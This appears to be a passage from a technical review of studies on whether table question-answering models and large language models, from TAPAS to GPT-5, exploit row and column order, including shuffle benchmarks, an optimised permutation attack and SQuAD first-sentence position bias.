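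In a second test, the researchers changed the operation in 70% of the questions, for example from a maximum to a sum, and neither model lost more than half a point. Their own model, which had learned from the marked cells, lost 0.2 points in each test. Neither test moved any rows, so the results are evidence of lucky answers but not of order shortcuts.

### Shuffled rows and columns in RobuT

The next generation of table models used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *ROBUT* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested several of these models on tables with reordered rows. Its benchmark covers WikiTableQuestions, WikiSQL (which has simpler questions) and SQA (which has series of linked questions).

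The benchmark contains ten kinds of change. Two replace column names with synonyms or abbreviations, and two rephrase either a few words of the question or all of it. Five alter the body of the table by shuffling its rows, shuffling its columns, splitting a column into several, hiding a column that the others imply, or adding a related column. The tenth combines several changes. The paper reports 143,477 pairs of original and altered examples in total, but its figures for the three datasets add up to 138,149 and include the unaltered development questions. Row shuffles make up 27,482 of the pairs and column shuffles 25,119.

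Zhao and colleagues trained four models on each dataset's own training questions:

- TAPAS picks cells from the table and a function to apply to them.
- TableFormer is a version of TAPAS that its designers built to ignore row and column order.
- TAPEX reads the question and table as one string and writes out the answer.
- OmniTab is TAPEX with further training on natural and artificial questions.

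They also gave the large language model GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) two worked examples in its prompt, with no further training. The table shows accuracy on WikiTableQuestions before and after each shuffle. "Kept" is the share of originally correct answers that were still correct after the shuffle, which the paper calls robustness accuracy.

| Model | Rows shuffled | Kept | Columns shuffled | Kept |
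|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 48.0% → 40.6% | 74.8% | 45.7% → 42.5% | 86.5% |
| TableFormer | 51.0% → 50.9% | 97.0% | 51.2% → 51.0% | 99.1% |
| TAPEX | 56.9% → 45.7% | 71.7% | 54.4% → 48.5% | 81.4% |
| OmniTab | 60.6% → 51.2% | 77.8% | 58.4% → 56.0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-3 | 42.9% → 38.5% | 90.2% | 40.9% → 40.0% | 93.3% |

The "kept" column shows more order sensitivity than the fall in accuracy does. When the rows were shuffled, TAPEX lost 28.3% of its correct answers, equal to 16.1% of all questions. Its accuracy fell by only 11.2 percentage points, so the shuffle must also have turned wrong answers into right ones on about 4.9% of questions.

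The losses were smaller on WikiSQL and SQA than on WikiTableQuestions. After a row shuffle, TAPEX kept 86.2% of its correct answers on WikiSQL and 88.9% on SQA, and TAPAS kept 91.1% and 85.0%. The *TableFormer* paper had earlier found a loss of between 3.7% and 6.5% for TAPAS on SQA when rows and columns moved. The larger loss on WikiTableQuestions is consistent with order shortcuts, since its questions are harder and include many superlatives, but harder questions may also be more fragile for other reasons.

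GPT-3 kept more of its correct answers than any model except TableFormer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models trained on these datasets had learned shortcuts from them, while GPT-3 was not trained on them. This is plausible, but the comparison is rough. They tested GPT-3 on 200 sampled questions per type of change, so its 4.4-point drop is about nine questions. They also generated its answers with some randomness, so an answer could change even for the same table. The newer gpt-3.5-turbo kept 88.7% of its correct answers, slightly less than GPT-3.

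They also noticed that answers in WikiTableQuestions often come from the first three or last two rows of the table, though they don't say how often. They suggest that the people who wrote the questions tended to look there. If so, a model could score higher by favouring the ends of a table, even when no column is sorted and the question doesn't ask for a comparison.

### Lookup questions and comparisons in FREB-TQA

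RobuT mixes all types of question, so a lower score after a shuffle could mean that a model used the sort order or that it had trouble finding a cell. Zhou and colleagues designed FREB-TQA to separate these causes. It tests three abilities: finding the right cells when the layout changes, using those cells instead of a shortcut, and calculating correctly when the values change. It has 8,590 questions and 75,205 altered examples, drawn from RobuT's three datasets and the financial dataset TAT.

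The tests covered TAPAS, TAPEX and OmniTab again, along with the language models GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 (7 billion parameters). They also covered Binder, which has GPT-3.5 write a query and then runs that query on the table.

The layout tests use only lookup questions, whose answer is in a single cell. Zhou and colleagues shuffled all the rows or columns, swapped rows with columns, or moved just the row or column that held the answer. On average, the systems were more vulnerable to column shuffles than to row shuffles. They also did worse when the answer was further down the table. The effect is clearest in SQA, where the changes in accuracy, in points, were:

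| System | Answer in top third | Middle third | Bottom third |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | −1.45 | −5.07 | −4.83 |
| TAPEX | +0.45 | −3.48 | −4.66 |
| OmniTab | +0.24 | −3.42 | −4.59 |
| Binder | −1.43 | −4.84 | −6.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.72 | −5.12 | −5.80 |
| LLaMA2 | −2.17 | −3.71 | −4.90 |

The paper calls the effects of column order and of placing the answer's row low in the table substantial, which seems too strong. No layout change except swapping rows with columns lowered any system's accuracy by more than 8 points on any dataset. Moving the answer's row changed TAPEX's accuracy on WikiSQL by at most 0.12 points, and on WikiTableQuestions its losses didn't grow steadily as the row moved down. The SQA test also has fewer than 160 questions, so a 5-point drop is a difference of seven or eight questions.

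Many individual answers also changed in ways these accuracy figures don't show. When the rows of WikiTableQuestions tables were reordered, GPT-3.5's accuracy on lookups fell by only 0.57 points, but 11.31% of its answers flipped between right and wrong, so about 5.9% went from right to wrong and 5.4% from wrong to right.

A sorted column can't help a model with a lookup, so comparing FREB-TQA with RobuT may help show whether models rely on sorting. The table lists how many points three models lost on WikiTableQuestions in each study.

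| Model | Rows, all question types (RobuT) | Rows, lookups only (FREB-TQA) | Columns, all question types (RobuT) | Columns, lookups only (FREB-TQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 7.4 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| TAPEX | 11.2 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| OmniTab | 9.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

On lookup questions alone, the performance loss from shuffling rows almost disappears for two of the models and shrinks by more than two thirds for the third. The loss from shuffling columns changes much less. Order shortcuts would produce this pattern, because row order, unlike column order, can reveal the answer to questions such as which nation won the most medals.

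Neither paper makes this comparison, and it has weaknesses. The two teams trained their models separately, and FREB-TQA's figures for WikiTableQuestions come from about 200 questions on fairly short tables. RobuT also removed only questions about absolute position. Questions such as "who is listed after Canada?" may have remained, and their correct answers change when the rows move. Shuffling might also reduce accuracy more on questions that need several rows, even if the model uses no shortcut.

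Zhou and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison within their own data, using questions from WikiTableQuestions that need more than one cell. The table shows how often answers flipped when the relevant rows moved.

| System | Flips, other questions | Flips, comparison questions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 4.04% | 10.98% | 6.94 |
| LLaMA2 | 12.89% | 17.11% | 4.22 |
| OmniTab | 6.02% | 7.37% | 1.35 |
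| TAPEX | 9.70% | 10.24% | 0.54 |
| Binder | 9.07% | 9.47% | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.40% | 16.62% | 0.22 |

The paper concludes that all six systems use shortcuts, because every difference is above zero. The evidence is reasonable for TAPAS and LLaMA2. The other differences may be noise, because the paper gives no margin of error for them, and flip rates in its row shuffles of lookup questions typically varied by 1 or 2 points between random runs. TAPEX's results are puzzling because it lost the most in RobuT's row shuffle, but its flip rate barely depended on whether the question asked for a comparison.

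The control could also hide some of the models' reliance on position. Zhao and colleagues suspect that question writers favoured the ends of tables. If so, position also helps predict some answers to questions that involve no comparison. Moving rows would then produce extra flips in both groups of questions, and the difference between the groups would understate how much the models rely on position.

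In another test, the researchers removed the cells that a question depends on. GPT-3.5 still answered 16.52% of the WikiTableQuestions questions correctly, compared with 42.06% with the full tables and 6.95% with no table. TAPEX and OmniTab also got some of the financial questions right without the relevant cells, and in every such case the answer was "2019". They had apparently learned that 2019 is a common answer, a shortcut that doesn't depend on the table's order.

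FREB-TQA also includes tables in which people changed one or two values so that the correct answer changed. In one example, the question is "Who received the least amount of votes?" and the answer is Olsson, with 4 votes. Changing Olsson's total to 361 makes the answer Leslie, who has 15. The rows stay in place, so a model that picks Olsson's row by its position will still answer Olsson. On WikiTableQuestions, 30.00% of TAPEX's answers flipped between right and wrong after such changes, compared with 5.65% after changes that left the answer the same. For Binder, which runs a query on the new values, the figures were 14.56% and 7.96%. The flip rates don't show whether a model repeated the old answer, and a model that did might have memorized the fact instead of using the row's position.

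### Does the model use the right rows?

*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021) studied a related task, in which a model classifies a statement as following from a table, contradicting it, or neither. The model was RoBERTa-large, a language model of the same generation as the one inside TAPAS. The tables were Wikipedia infoboxes, the fact boxes beside an article. The infobox for the album *Breakfast in America*, for example, has rows for the release date, length, genre and producer.

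Shuffling the rows changed about 9% of the model's predictions on two test sets and 14% on a third with longer tables. The tables were infoboxes, whose rows aren't ranked, so the model couldn't have found the largest value by taking the top row. It could still have learned where certain facts usually appear, such as the release date near the top. A shuffle test can therefore show that a model is sensitive to row order without showing that it relies on "take the first row".

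Gupta and colleagues then asked people to mark the rows that each statement depends on. When they deleted such a row, the right prediction became "neither", but the model failed to switch to it in 76% of cases where it had predicted that the statement followed and 79% where it had predicted a contradiction. They also compared the marked rows with the rows whose removal changed the model's prediction. The model was right on 70% of all statements, made up of 21% where it used all the marked rows, 12% where its evidence was partly correct, and 37% where its evidence was wrong. Deleting one row at a time can miss evidence that two rows share, so these figures may make the model look somewhat worse than it was.

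When the researchers changed facts in a way that changed the correct label, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 44.0%. For example, moving the album's release from March to December 1979 makes it true that the album came out at the end of the year. When the changes left the correct label the same, accuracy was 69.7%. The model therefore seems to have relied partly on information learned in training or on the wording of the statement. A shuffle test can't detect this, because shuffling doesn't change the correct answer.

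### A test that isolates an order shortcut

Four versions of the medal table show what a better test would need. The table lists only the four nations, and the question is which of them won the most gold medals.

| Version | Compare the counts | Take the first row | Remember the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with Norway first on 10 | Norway | Norway | Norway |
| Chile moved to the top | Norway | Chile | Norway |
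| Original order, but Canada has 12 | Canada | Norway | Norway |
| Chile at the top and Canada has 12 | Canada | Chile | Norway |

Moving Chile to the top catches a model that always picks the first row, but a model that remembers the answer still passes. Changing Canada's count catches both mistakes but doesn't show which one the model made. The last version is the only one where each method gives a different answer.

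A test for order shortcuts should therefore meet four conditions:

- It uses superlative questions, or at least reports them separately, with lookup questions as a control.
- It compares a sorted table with a shuffled version that contains the same facts.
- It counts how many wrong answers name the new first row.
- It includes a version in which the correct answer changes.

It should also avoid ties and either remove the Total row or keep it at the bottom. Counting how many answers come from the last row would also be useful, because the values in some columns increase from top to bottom.

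The third condition gives a number to compare with chance. If a table has ten nations and a wrong one is at the top, errors spread evenly over the nine wrong nations would name the top one 11% of the time. A much higher share suggests the first-row rule. The model might also name the top row whenever it gets lost, which is where the lookup questions help. Suppose that every test table has a wrong answer in its top row. Let t be the share of superlative questions for which the model names that row, and g the same share for lookup questions. If a model that isn't using the shortcut names the top row equally often for both types, the share of superlative questions on which it uses the shortcut is

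s = (t − g)/(1 − g).

With t = 30% and g = 4%, s is about 27%.

A model that reads the whole table could also check that the Gold column is sorted before taking the first row. It would pass this test, and should, because its method gives the right answer in every version of the table.

The next table compares the studies in this section with the four conditions.

| Study | Superlatives separate | Same facts, new row order | Counts answers from the new first row | Correct answer changes |
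|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mudrakarta and colleagues, on altered tables | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cho and colleagues | No | No | No | Only by changing the question |
| Gupta and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes, in a separate test |
| Zhao and colleagues (RobuT) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Zhou and colleagues (FREB-TQA) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in a separate test |

FREB-TQA comes closest to testing for this shortcut, but it doesn't report results for sorted tables separately and never combines a new row order with a new correct answer. None of the five studies counts how often a wrong answer matches the new first row. The RobuT and FREB-TQA researchers could count this without a new experiment if they kept the models' answers, by comparing each wrong answer with the first row of the shuffled table.

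## Do current large language models still depend on row order?

Language models up to at least GPT-5 still do worse on tables when the rows and columns are shuffled. There is much less evidence that this is because they take the first row. Some results suggest that they instead have trouble finding the right cells in the text.

### How a table becomes text

A language model reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words, numbers or pieces of them, and each token has a position in that sequence. Linearisation turns a table into such a sequence, usually one row after another. Without its Total row, the medal table might look like this:

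`Nation | Gold | Norway | 10 | Canada | 7 | Japan | 4 | Chile | 1`

Swapping the first two nations gives the first line below, and swapping the two columns of the original gives the second:

`Nation | Gold | Canada | 7 | Norway | 10 | Japan | 4 | Chile | 1`

`Gold | Nation | 10 | Norway | 7 | Canada | 4 | Japan | 1 | Chile`

All three lines contain the same facts. Moving a row changes only where its text, such as "Norway | 10", appears, while moving a column changes the text of every row. Linearisation also puts unrelated cells next to each other. In the first line, Norway's 10 comes right before "Canada" only because one row ends where the next begins.

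A language model, unlike Neural Programmer's selector, receives the row order together with the facts, so the order can affect which cells it finds, what it does with them and what it writes.

### GPT-5 and DeepSeek on shuffled tables

Xing, He and colleagues (2025) built *MMTU*, a benchmark of 28,136 questions covering 25 kinds of work with tables, from filling in a missing value to writing database queries. GPT-5 had the best overall score, 69.6%. They then shuffled the tables for four models: GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, and GPT-5-Chat and DeepSeek-V3, which don't.

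All four did worse with shuffled rows, worse again with shuffled columns, and worst with both. The paper shows these drops only in a chart, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Xing and colleagues kept the three left-most columns in place because those usually hold the names that identify each row, yet shuffling the other columns still lowered performance more than shuffling the rows did.

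Question answering is only one of the 25 tasks, and some of the others ask about position. One asks for the index of a given value, and another can require the number of the column to transform. The right answers to these questions change when the table is shuffled, and the description of the shuffling test doesn't include how they were handled. Part of the drop might therefore come from questions that a correct model should answer differently after the shuffle.

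### A search for the most harmful order

A random shuffle may be harmless, so Dong and colleagues looked for the most damaging arrangements. These are hard to find by trial and error because a table with eight rows and eight columns has 8! × 8!, or about 1.6 billion, arrangements. Adding one row and one column raises that to about 130 billion.

They write a reordered table as P_r T P_c, where T is the table, P_r is a matrix that reorders the rows and P_c one that reorders the columns. Each matrix contains only zeros and ones, with a single 1 in every row and column. The header always stays at the top. The search tries to make the correct answer as improbable as possible, which means maximising

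L = −Σ log P(Aₜ | P_r T P_c, Q, earlier tokens of A),

where Q is the question, A the correct answer and Aₜ its t-th token.

Gradients could show which changes raise L, but only for quantities that can change gradually, and a row can't move by a tenth of a place. The search therefore uses an approach similar to the soft selection in Neural Programmer's training. It replaces each reordering matrix with a doubly stochastic one, whose entries can be fractions between 0 and 1 as long as every row and column adds up to 1. With entries of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, the first place in the table would hold a blend of 70% Norway and 30% Canada. By a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, the matrices available to the search are exactly the real reorderings and their weighted averages.

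To get such a matrix, the method starts with any table of numbers and makes them positive by taking exponentials. It then divides each row by its sum, divides each column by its sum, and repeats. This is Sinkhorn normalisation. Starting from the positive numbers

| | Norway | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 2 | 1 |
| Second place | 1 | 1 |

the first round gives 0.57 and 0.40 in the top row and 0.43 and 0.60 in the bottom row. The columns now add up to 1, but the rows don't quite. After more rounds the matrix settles at 0.59 and 0.41 in the top row, and the reverse in the bottom row.

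A blend of Norway and Canada isn't a table that anyone could give to a model, so the search also has to end near a real reordering. Dong and colleagues add a penalty on the entropy of each matrix,

H(D) = −Σ Dᵢⱼ log Dᵢⱼ.

The entropy is 0 for a real reordering. With two rows, it reaches its maximum of 1.39 when all four entries are 0.5. A common alternative is to sharpen the matrix with a very low "temperature", but this caused numerical errors at the low precision that language models often run at.

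Position numbers can't be fractions either, so during the search the model receives blended cell contents with the position numbers of the nearest real reordering. After 20 steps, which take about ten seconds per question on one graphics processor, the method again finds the nearest real reordering and uses it as the attack. In the example, Norway goes first because 0.59 is larger than 0.41.

The search needs access to a model's internals, so it only works directly on open models. A version that doesn't use the correct answer, and instead moves the model's output as far as possible from its original output, was nearly as harmful.

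### How much the scores fell

Dong and colleagues used three datasets: WikiTableQuestions, the financial dataset TAT-QA, and FeTaQA, where most questions are lookups. The tables are small, averaging 10 to 12 rows and 4 or 5 columns. The researchers excluded questions about position with the filter described earlier, which removed 0.6% of FeTaQA and nothing from TAT-QA.

Gemini 2.5 then marked each answer from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the reference answer. Its input included the question and both answers but not the table, so the table's order could not influence the marking directly. On 500 answers, its marks had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with those of human raters. Gemini 2.5 was also one of the models tested, so it marked its own answers. If it marked them too generously, its scores would probably rise on both original and shuffled tables.

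These are the average scores on WikiTableQuestions:

| Model | Original | One random shuffle | Worst of 20 random shuffles | Optimised order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | not possible |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 | not possible |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

All of these shuffles moved columns as well as rows. On TAT-QA, one random shuffle lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.96 to 0.68 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 0.49 to 0.28. The paper's text gives 0.50 and 0.41 for Llama, but those numbers match its FeTaQA table. On FeTaQA, GPT-4o's score fell only from 0.94 to 0.90.

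The differences between columns are more informative than the scores themselves, which aren't accuracies. GPT-4o's 0.95 is well above the 80.5% accuracy that *TabTracer* lists for the newer Qwen3-32B on the same dataset, so either the marking was lenient or the questions were easier.

Most of the damage doesn't need an attacker. Qwen2.5-14B lost 0.14 under a single random shuffle and only another 0.07 under the optimised one.

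Every model in the table also did clearly worse with a random row and column order than with the original, so the original order seems to help. If order only added noise to the answers, the two would score about the same on average. When only the worst result from 20 shuffles per question was counted, GPT-4o still scored 0.65. If each shuffle had a separate 22% chance of spoiling any of its answers, almost none would survive all 20, since 0.78²⁰ is about 0.007. Some questions therefore seem to fail under many arrangements, while most survive nearly all of them.

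The original order may help for several reasons. The rows may be in a useful order, as in the medal table, or the names may come first in each row, where names usually appear. The tables have also long been public, so the models may have memorized them in training, and the familiar layout could help a model recall an answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Do the models take the first row?

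Reversing the rows of a sorted table helps test whether a model always takes the top row, because such a model would then pick the worst row instead of the best. Dong and colleagues reversed the rows and columns separately, and the next table shows how much each change lowered the scores.

| Model | Change | WikiTableQuestions | TAT-QA | FeTaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Rows reversed | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
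| GPT-4o | Columns reversed | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Rows reversed | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Columns reversed | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Rows reversed | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Columns reversed | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Rows reversed | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Columns reversed | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Reversing the columns did more harm in all 12 comparisons. A tendency to favor the first row can't explain that, because reversing the columns leaves the top row at the top.

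The row results also limit how common this shortcut can be. In Pasupat and Liang's sample, 24.5% of WikiTableQuestions questions needed a superlative. If GPT-4o had answered all of them correctly by taking the top row, reversing the rows should have lowered its score by roughly 0.24. Its score fell by 0.04, about a sixth of that.

That estimate could be too low, because reversing the rows makes the first-row rule correct for some tables, those with the answer in the bottom row. If the rule gave the right answer to 10% of all questions on the original tables and to 6% on the reversed ones, the score would fall by only 0.04 even though the model had used the shortcut on both sets. The paper also reports no separate scores for superlatives or for sorted tables.

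A second weakness of reversal is that the reversed table is still sorted, so a model could find the answer by comparing only the first and last rows and returning the one with more medals. The next table compares this rule with two others on the four nations. The shuffled order is Japan, Norway, Chile, Canada.

| Rule | Original | Reversed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare every count | Norway | Norway | Norway |
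| Take the first row | Norway | Chile | Japan |
| Compare only the first and last rows | Norway | Norway | Canada |

The third rule is also an order shortcut, since it relies on the table being sorted, but it passes the reversal test perfectly. Only a random shuffle of the rows exposes it, and the random shuffles for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 also moved the columns. The results are therefore good evidence against widespread reliance on the top row, but weak evidence against order shortcuts in general. A better test would count how many wrong answers name the new first row, as in the conditions set out for the earlier table models.

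The models in this experiment also answered in text, without running code. Code that sorts a column would normally return the same nation after the rows are reversed, but Liu and colleagues' results with GPT-3.5 show that access to Python doesn't guarantee a consistent answer.

### One failure in detail

Dong and colleagues print one example in full, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table lists nine sports competitions, and the question is which had the largest average match attendance. The answer is rugby league's State of Origin series, with 62,202. It is in the eighth row, so taking the first or last row would have given the wrong answer even on the original table. The model compared the averages and answered correctly.

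The attack moved the State of Origin series to the sixth row and the attendance figures to the last column. This time the model started copying out the table. It misspelled several names, turned 62,202 into 62.202, and ended with "The maximum value in average Match attendance is 62". The score fell from 0.9 to 0.1.

The model named neither the new first row nor the new last one, so this doesn't look like an order shortcut. It may have found the right value, since its answer breaks off at "62", which could be the start of 62.202. In that case, its mistake was not naming the competition.

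The researchers also compared the model's attention on the two versions, using its middle layers. Attention weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes or writes another one. The middle layers are a reasonable choice because *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) found across 16 language models that these layers pick out the cells relevant to a question.

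| Attention from | Attention to | Original | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | The name "State of Origin series" | 0.0149 | 0.0032 |
| Answer | Its attendance, 62,202 | 0.0082 | 0.0025 |
| Start of a row | End of the row before | 0.0174 | 0.0261 |
| Tokens in a row | Other tokens in the same row | 0.0093 | 0.0086 |

The last two lines, which cover all the layers, show more attention across the meaningless boundaries between rows, such as the one between Norway's 10 and "Canada" in the medal table, and slightly less within rows. Dong and colleagues conclude that the new layout led the model to the wrong evidence.

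That is plausible, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the two answers are so different. The first is short and about one competition, while the second copies out seven rows. The model has to attend to each row it copies, which alone would lower its average attention to any single row. The attention weights may therefore reflect what the model was writing as much as why it went wrong. A fairer test would compare both versions while the model writes the same answer. The result also comes from one question and one small model, and the attack chose the arrangement because it caused a failure.

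### Rows near the top and rows far apart

A more controlled experiment also suggests that the models don't habitually choose the first row. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (October 2026) tested models on tables with errors such as missing or impossible values. The models had to list every row with an error that could change the answer to a question. For example, if someone had typed Chile's gold count as 100, a model should list Chile's row.

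For 60 questions, the researchers moved the faulty rows as a block to five positions, ranging from the top of the table to the bottom. They did this with three different orders of the remaining rows. The results table shows how often each model listed all the faulty rows, first when it only read the data and then when it could also inspect the data with Python.

| Model | Reading, errors near the top | Reading, near the bottom | Python, near the top | Python, near the bottom |
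|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1% | 72.8% | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8% | 59.4% | 38.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9% | 60.6% | 68.9% | 72.2% |

All three models overlooked errors more often near the top of the table. When the models only read the table, the 95% confidence intervals for the difference excluded zero. When they used Python, the differences were smaller and the intervals included zero, so the effect may disappear.

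When the errors were near the bottom, a larger share of the rows the models listed were also correct, so listing extra rows doesn't explain the difference in scores. The measure alone couldn't rule this out, because it doesn't penalise extra rows and a model could score well by listing nearly every row.

Finding errors is a different task from answering questions, so a model could overlook mistakes in the top rows and still favour those rows in its answers. But if the models simply paid most attention to the top of a table, we would expect the opposite result.

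The distance between faulty rows also mattered. A second experiment compared faulty rows kept together with faulty rows spread apart, with the same average position. When the models only read the table, spreading the rows apart lowered the share of complete lists by 16.2 percentage points for Qwen Plus, 9.6 for MiniMax-M2.5 and 7.9 for GPT-5 Mini. When they used Python, the share fell by between 2 and 4 points. In a further test with missing values in 41 other tables, spreading the rows apart lowered the score of an older model, Qwen-Turbo, from 80.5% to 48.0%.

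This suggests that a shuffle could also cause errors by separating similar rows that sorting had put together. In a table of race results sorted by date, all the races from 2005 are next to each other, and a shuffle scatters them. A model counting the wins in 2005 could then miss one, even if it had never used the sort order to guess an answer.

### Why columns matter more

Dong and colleagues suggest that moving columns does more harm than moving rows because it changes the text inside every row. *Towards Platonic Representation for Table Reasoning* (2026) found the same pattern in embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent a text. On a measure where higher values mean less change, GPT-3.5 scored 0.77 when all the rows moved and 0.42 when all the columns moved.

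Difficulty matching values to headings is likely part of the problem. In a linearised table, a model has to use a number's place in the row to work out which heading it belongs to. Xing and colleagues describe a model that counted the sixth column of a baseball table as the fifth and so transformed the wrong column. They also found that GPT-5-Chat and DeepSeek-V3 did better with JSON, which can repeat the heading beside each value. They attribute this to values being easier to match to columns.

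Work on retrieval is consistent with this explanation. A retriever finds the table a model needs to answer a question from a large collection, often by comparing embeddings. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, wrote each row as a sentence that pairs every value with its column name, then shuffled the pairs. One retriever ranked the right table first for 23.2% of questions with the original order and 25.2% with the shuffled order. Column order seems to matter very little when each value comes with its heading, although the test covered retrievers, not models that answer questions.

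The same study found a more basic weakness in retrieval. Tian and colleagues shuffled the values within each column separately, which changes the facts, as in Pasupat and Liang's fictitious tables. The share of questions for which the retriever ranked the right table first fell only from 37.1% to 31.4%. Those percentages are consistent with a set of 70 questions, in which case the difference would be four questions. A system that has to find its own tables could therefore fail at retrieval, before row order affects the answer.

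### The newest models

Searches of arXiv in October 2026 found no row-order test of the flagship models released that year. The October study ran its models in August and September 2026, but its position tests used GPT-5 Mini and two other models that aren't their developers' newest. It used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash only to test a proposed remedy, without comparing row positions. The best direct evidence of the effect's size in widely used models still comes from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may well be less sensitive to row order, especially when they run code. Xing and colleagues have published their questions and code, so other researchers could repeat the shuffling test on newer models.

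## Do models use the order of sentences, answer options and premises in the same way?

Models use the order of sentences, answer options and premises differently. Researchers have produced clear order shortcuts in text passages by making the answer's position predictable in the training data. In multiple-choice questions, an option's position usually doesn't predict whether it is correct, and models mainly default to a particular letter or position when they can't identify the answer. The order of premises, the statements a model has to reason from, affects how well it connects the steps of its reasoning.

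### Answers in the first sentence

SQuAD is a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and every answer is a phrase in the paragraph. About a third of its training questions (28,263 of 87,599) have the answer in the first sentence. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained three models on only those questions, so looking in the first sentence always worked during training. They then tested the models on the standard development questions. The table gives F1 scores.

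| Model | Answer in the first sentence | Answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.91% | 4.34% |
| BERT | 85.81% | 12.12% |
| XLNet (a language model like BERT) | 87.24% | 16.77% |

BERT scored 37.48% overall. It scored 85.06% when trained on a random sample of the same size, so the low score wasn't due to a lack of training questions.

Cutting each passage in the first-sentence training set down to its first sentence raised BERT's overall score to 81.18%, and shuffling the sentences raised it to 81.90%. When a passage has only one sentence, looking in the first sentence doesn't narrow down the answer, so the model has to use the question. In a shuffled passage, the answer is often in a later sentence. The same questions could therefore teach BERT to find answers anywhere in a passage, but they didn't do so when the answer was always in the first sentence of a full passage.

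This is an order shortcut much like "take the first row". Ko and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers came from the first sentence, which would be the most direct evidence, but the two controls make other explanations unlikely.

The full SQuAD training set didn't have this effect. BERT trained on it scored 88.68% when the answer was in the first sentence and 88.61% when it was elsewhere. The experiment shows what a model learns from an extreme dataset, so it isn't evidence that ordinary SQuAD models relied on the first sentence.

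### How easily models learn the position

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared this shortcut with two others. In one, the model picks the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question. In the other, it picks the only phrase of the right type, such as the only date. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions where all three shortcuts worked, then tested them on questions where only one did.

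On both datasets, the models scored highest when the position shortcut worked, and this was already true early in training. But they also scored higher when one of the other shortcuts worked than when none did, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts.

To measure how easy each shortcut is to learn, the researchers trained a model on a small part of the data, used it to predict the answers in the next part, and repeated this with larger and larger parts. The total cost is

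L = Σ −log₂ p(correct answer),

where each probability comes from a model trained only on the earlier parts. A low total means that the model needed few examples before its predictions became good. The totals below are in thousands of bits, for training sets where only one of the shortcuts works.

| Dataset and model | Position | Shared words | Answer type |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, BERT | 4.65 | 4.94 | 5.75 |
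| SQuAD, RoBERTa | 4.22 | 3.73 | 4.52 |
| NaturalQuestions, BERT | 6.28 | 12.24 | 11.76 |
| NaturalQuestions, RoBERTa | 5.37 | 9.08 | 8.83 |

Position was by far the easiest shortcut to learn on NaturalQuestions, whose questions are real Google searches. On SQuAD the differences were smaller, and RoBERTa learned to match words more easily than to use position.

Shinoda and colleagues then trained BERT on 5,000 SQuAD questions and varied the share of counterexamples, which in this case are questions whose answer isn't in the first sentence. BERT scored equally well on counterexamples and other questions when 70% of the training questions were counterexamples. The share is about 68% in the full SQuAD training set, which may be why Ko and colleagues found no difference between the two kinds of question there.

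The 70% figure probably depends on passage length. If answers were spread evenly over five sentences, 80% would be outside the first, so a figure of 70% would still slightly favour the first sentence. Equal scores also don't prove that the shortcut is gone. If questions about first sentences are harder for some other reason, a remaining preference for that sentence could offset the difficulty.

### Distractor sentences and the retraining failure

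A model can also answer incorrectly because a sentence resembles the question, wherever that sentence is in the passage. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added misleading sentences, called distractors, to the end of SQuAD passages. They made each one by changing some words of the question, inventing an answer and turning the result into a statement. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the distractor was "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." This sentence doesn't answer the question or contradict the correct answer.

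Jia and Liang tested 16 models with up to five distractors per question and scored each model on the most harmful one. The average F1 score fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. They examined four of the models more closely and found that when a distractor turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer came from the distractor 96.6% of the time. People's scores fell from 92.6% to 79.5% in the same test, partly because up to five versions of each question gave them more chances to make a mistake. With one randomly chosen distractor, people scored 89.2%.

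Every distractor was at the end, so these results could reflect a bias toward the last sentence. Wang and Bansal (2018) tested this in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* by moving the distractors. Their model, a stronger version of BiDAF, scored 42.45% with the distractor at the end, 41.46% with it at the start and 40.48% with it in a random place. Position made almost no difference, so the shortcut here was matching words.

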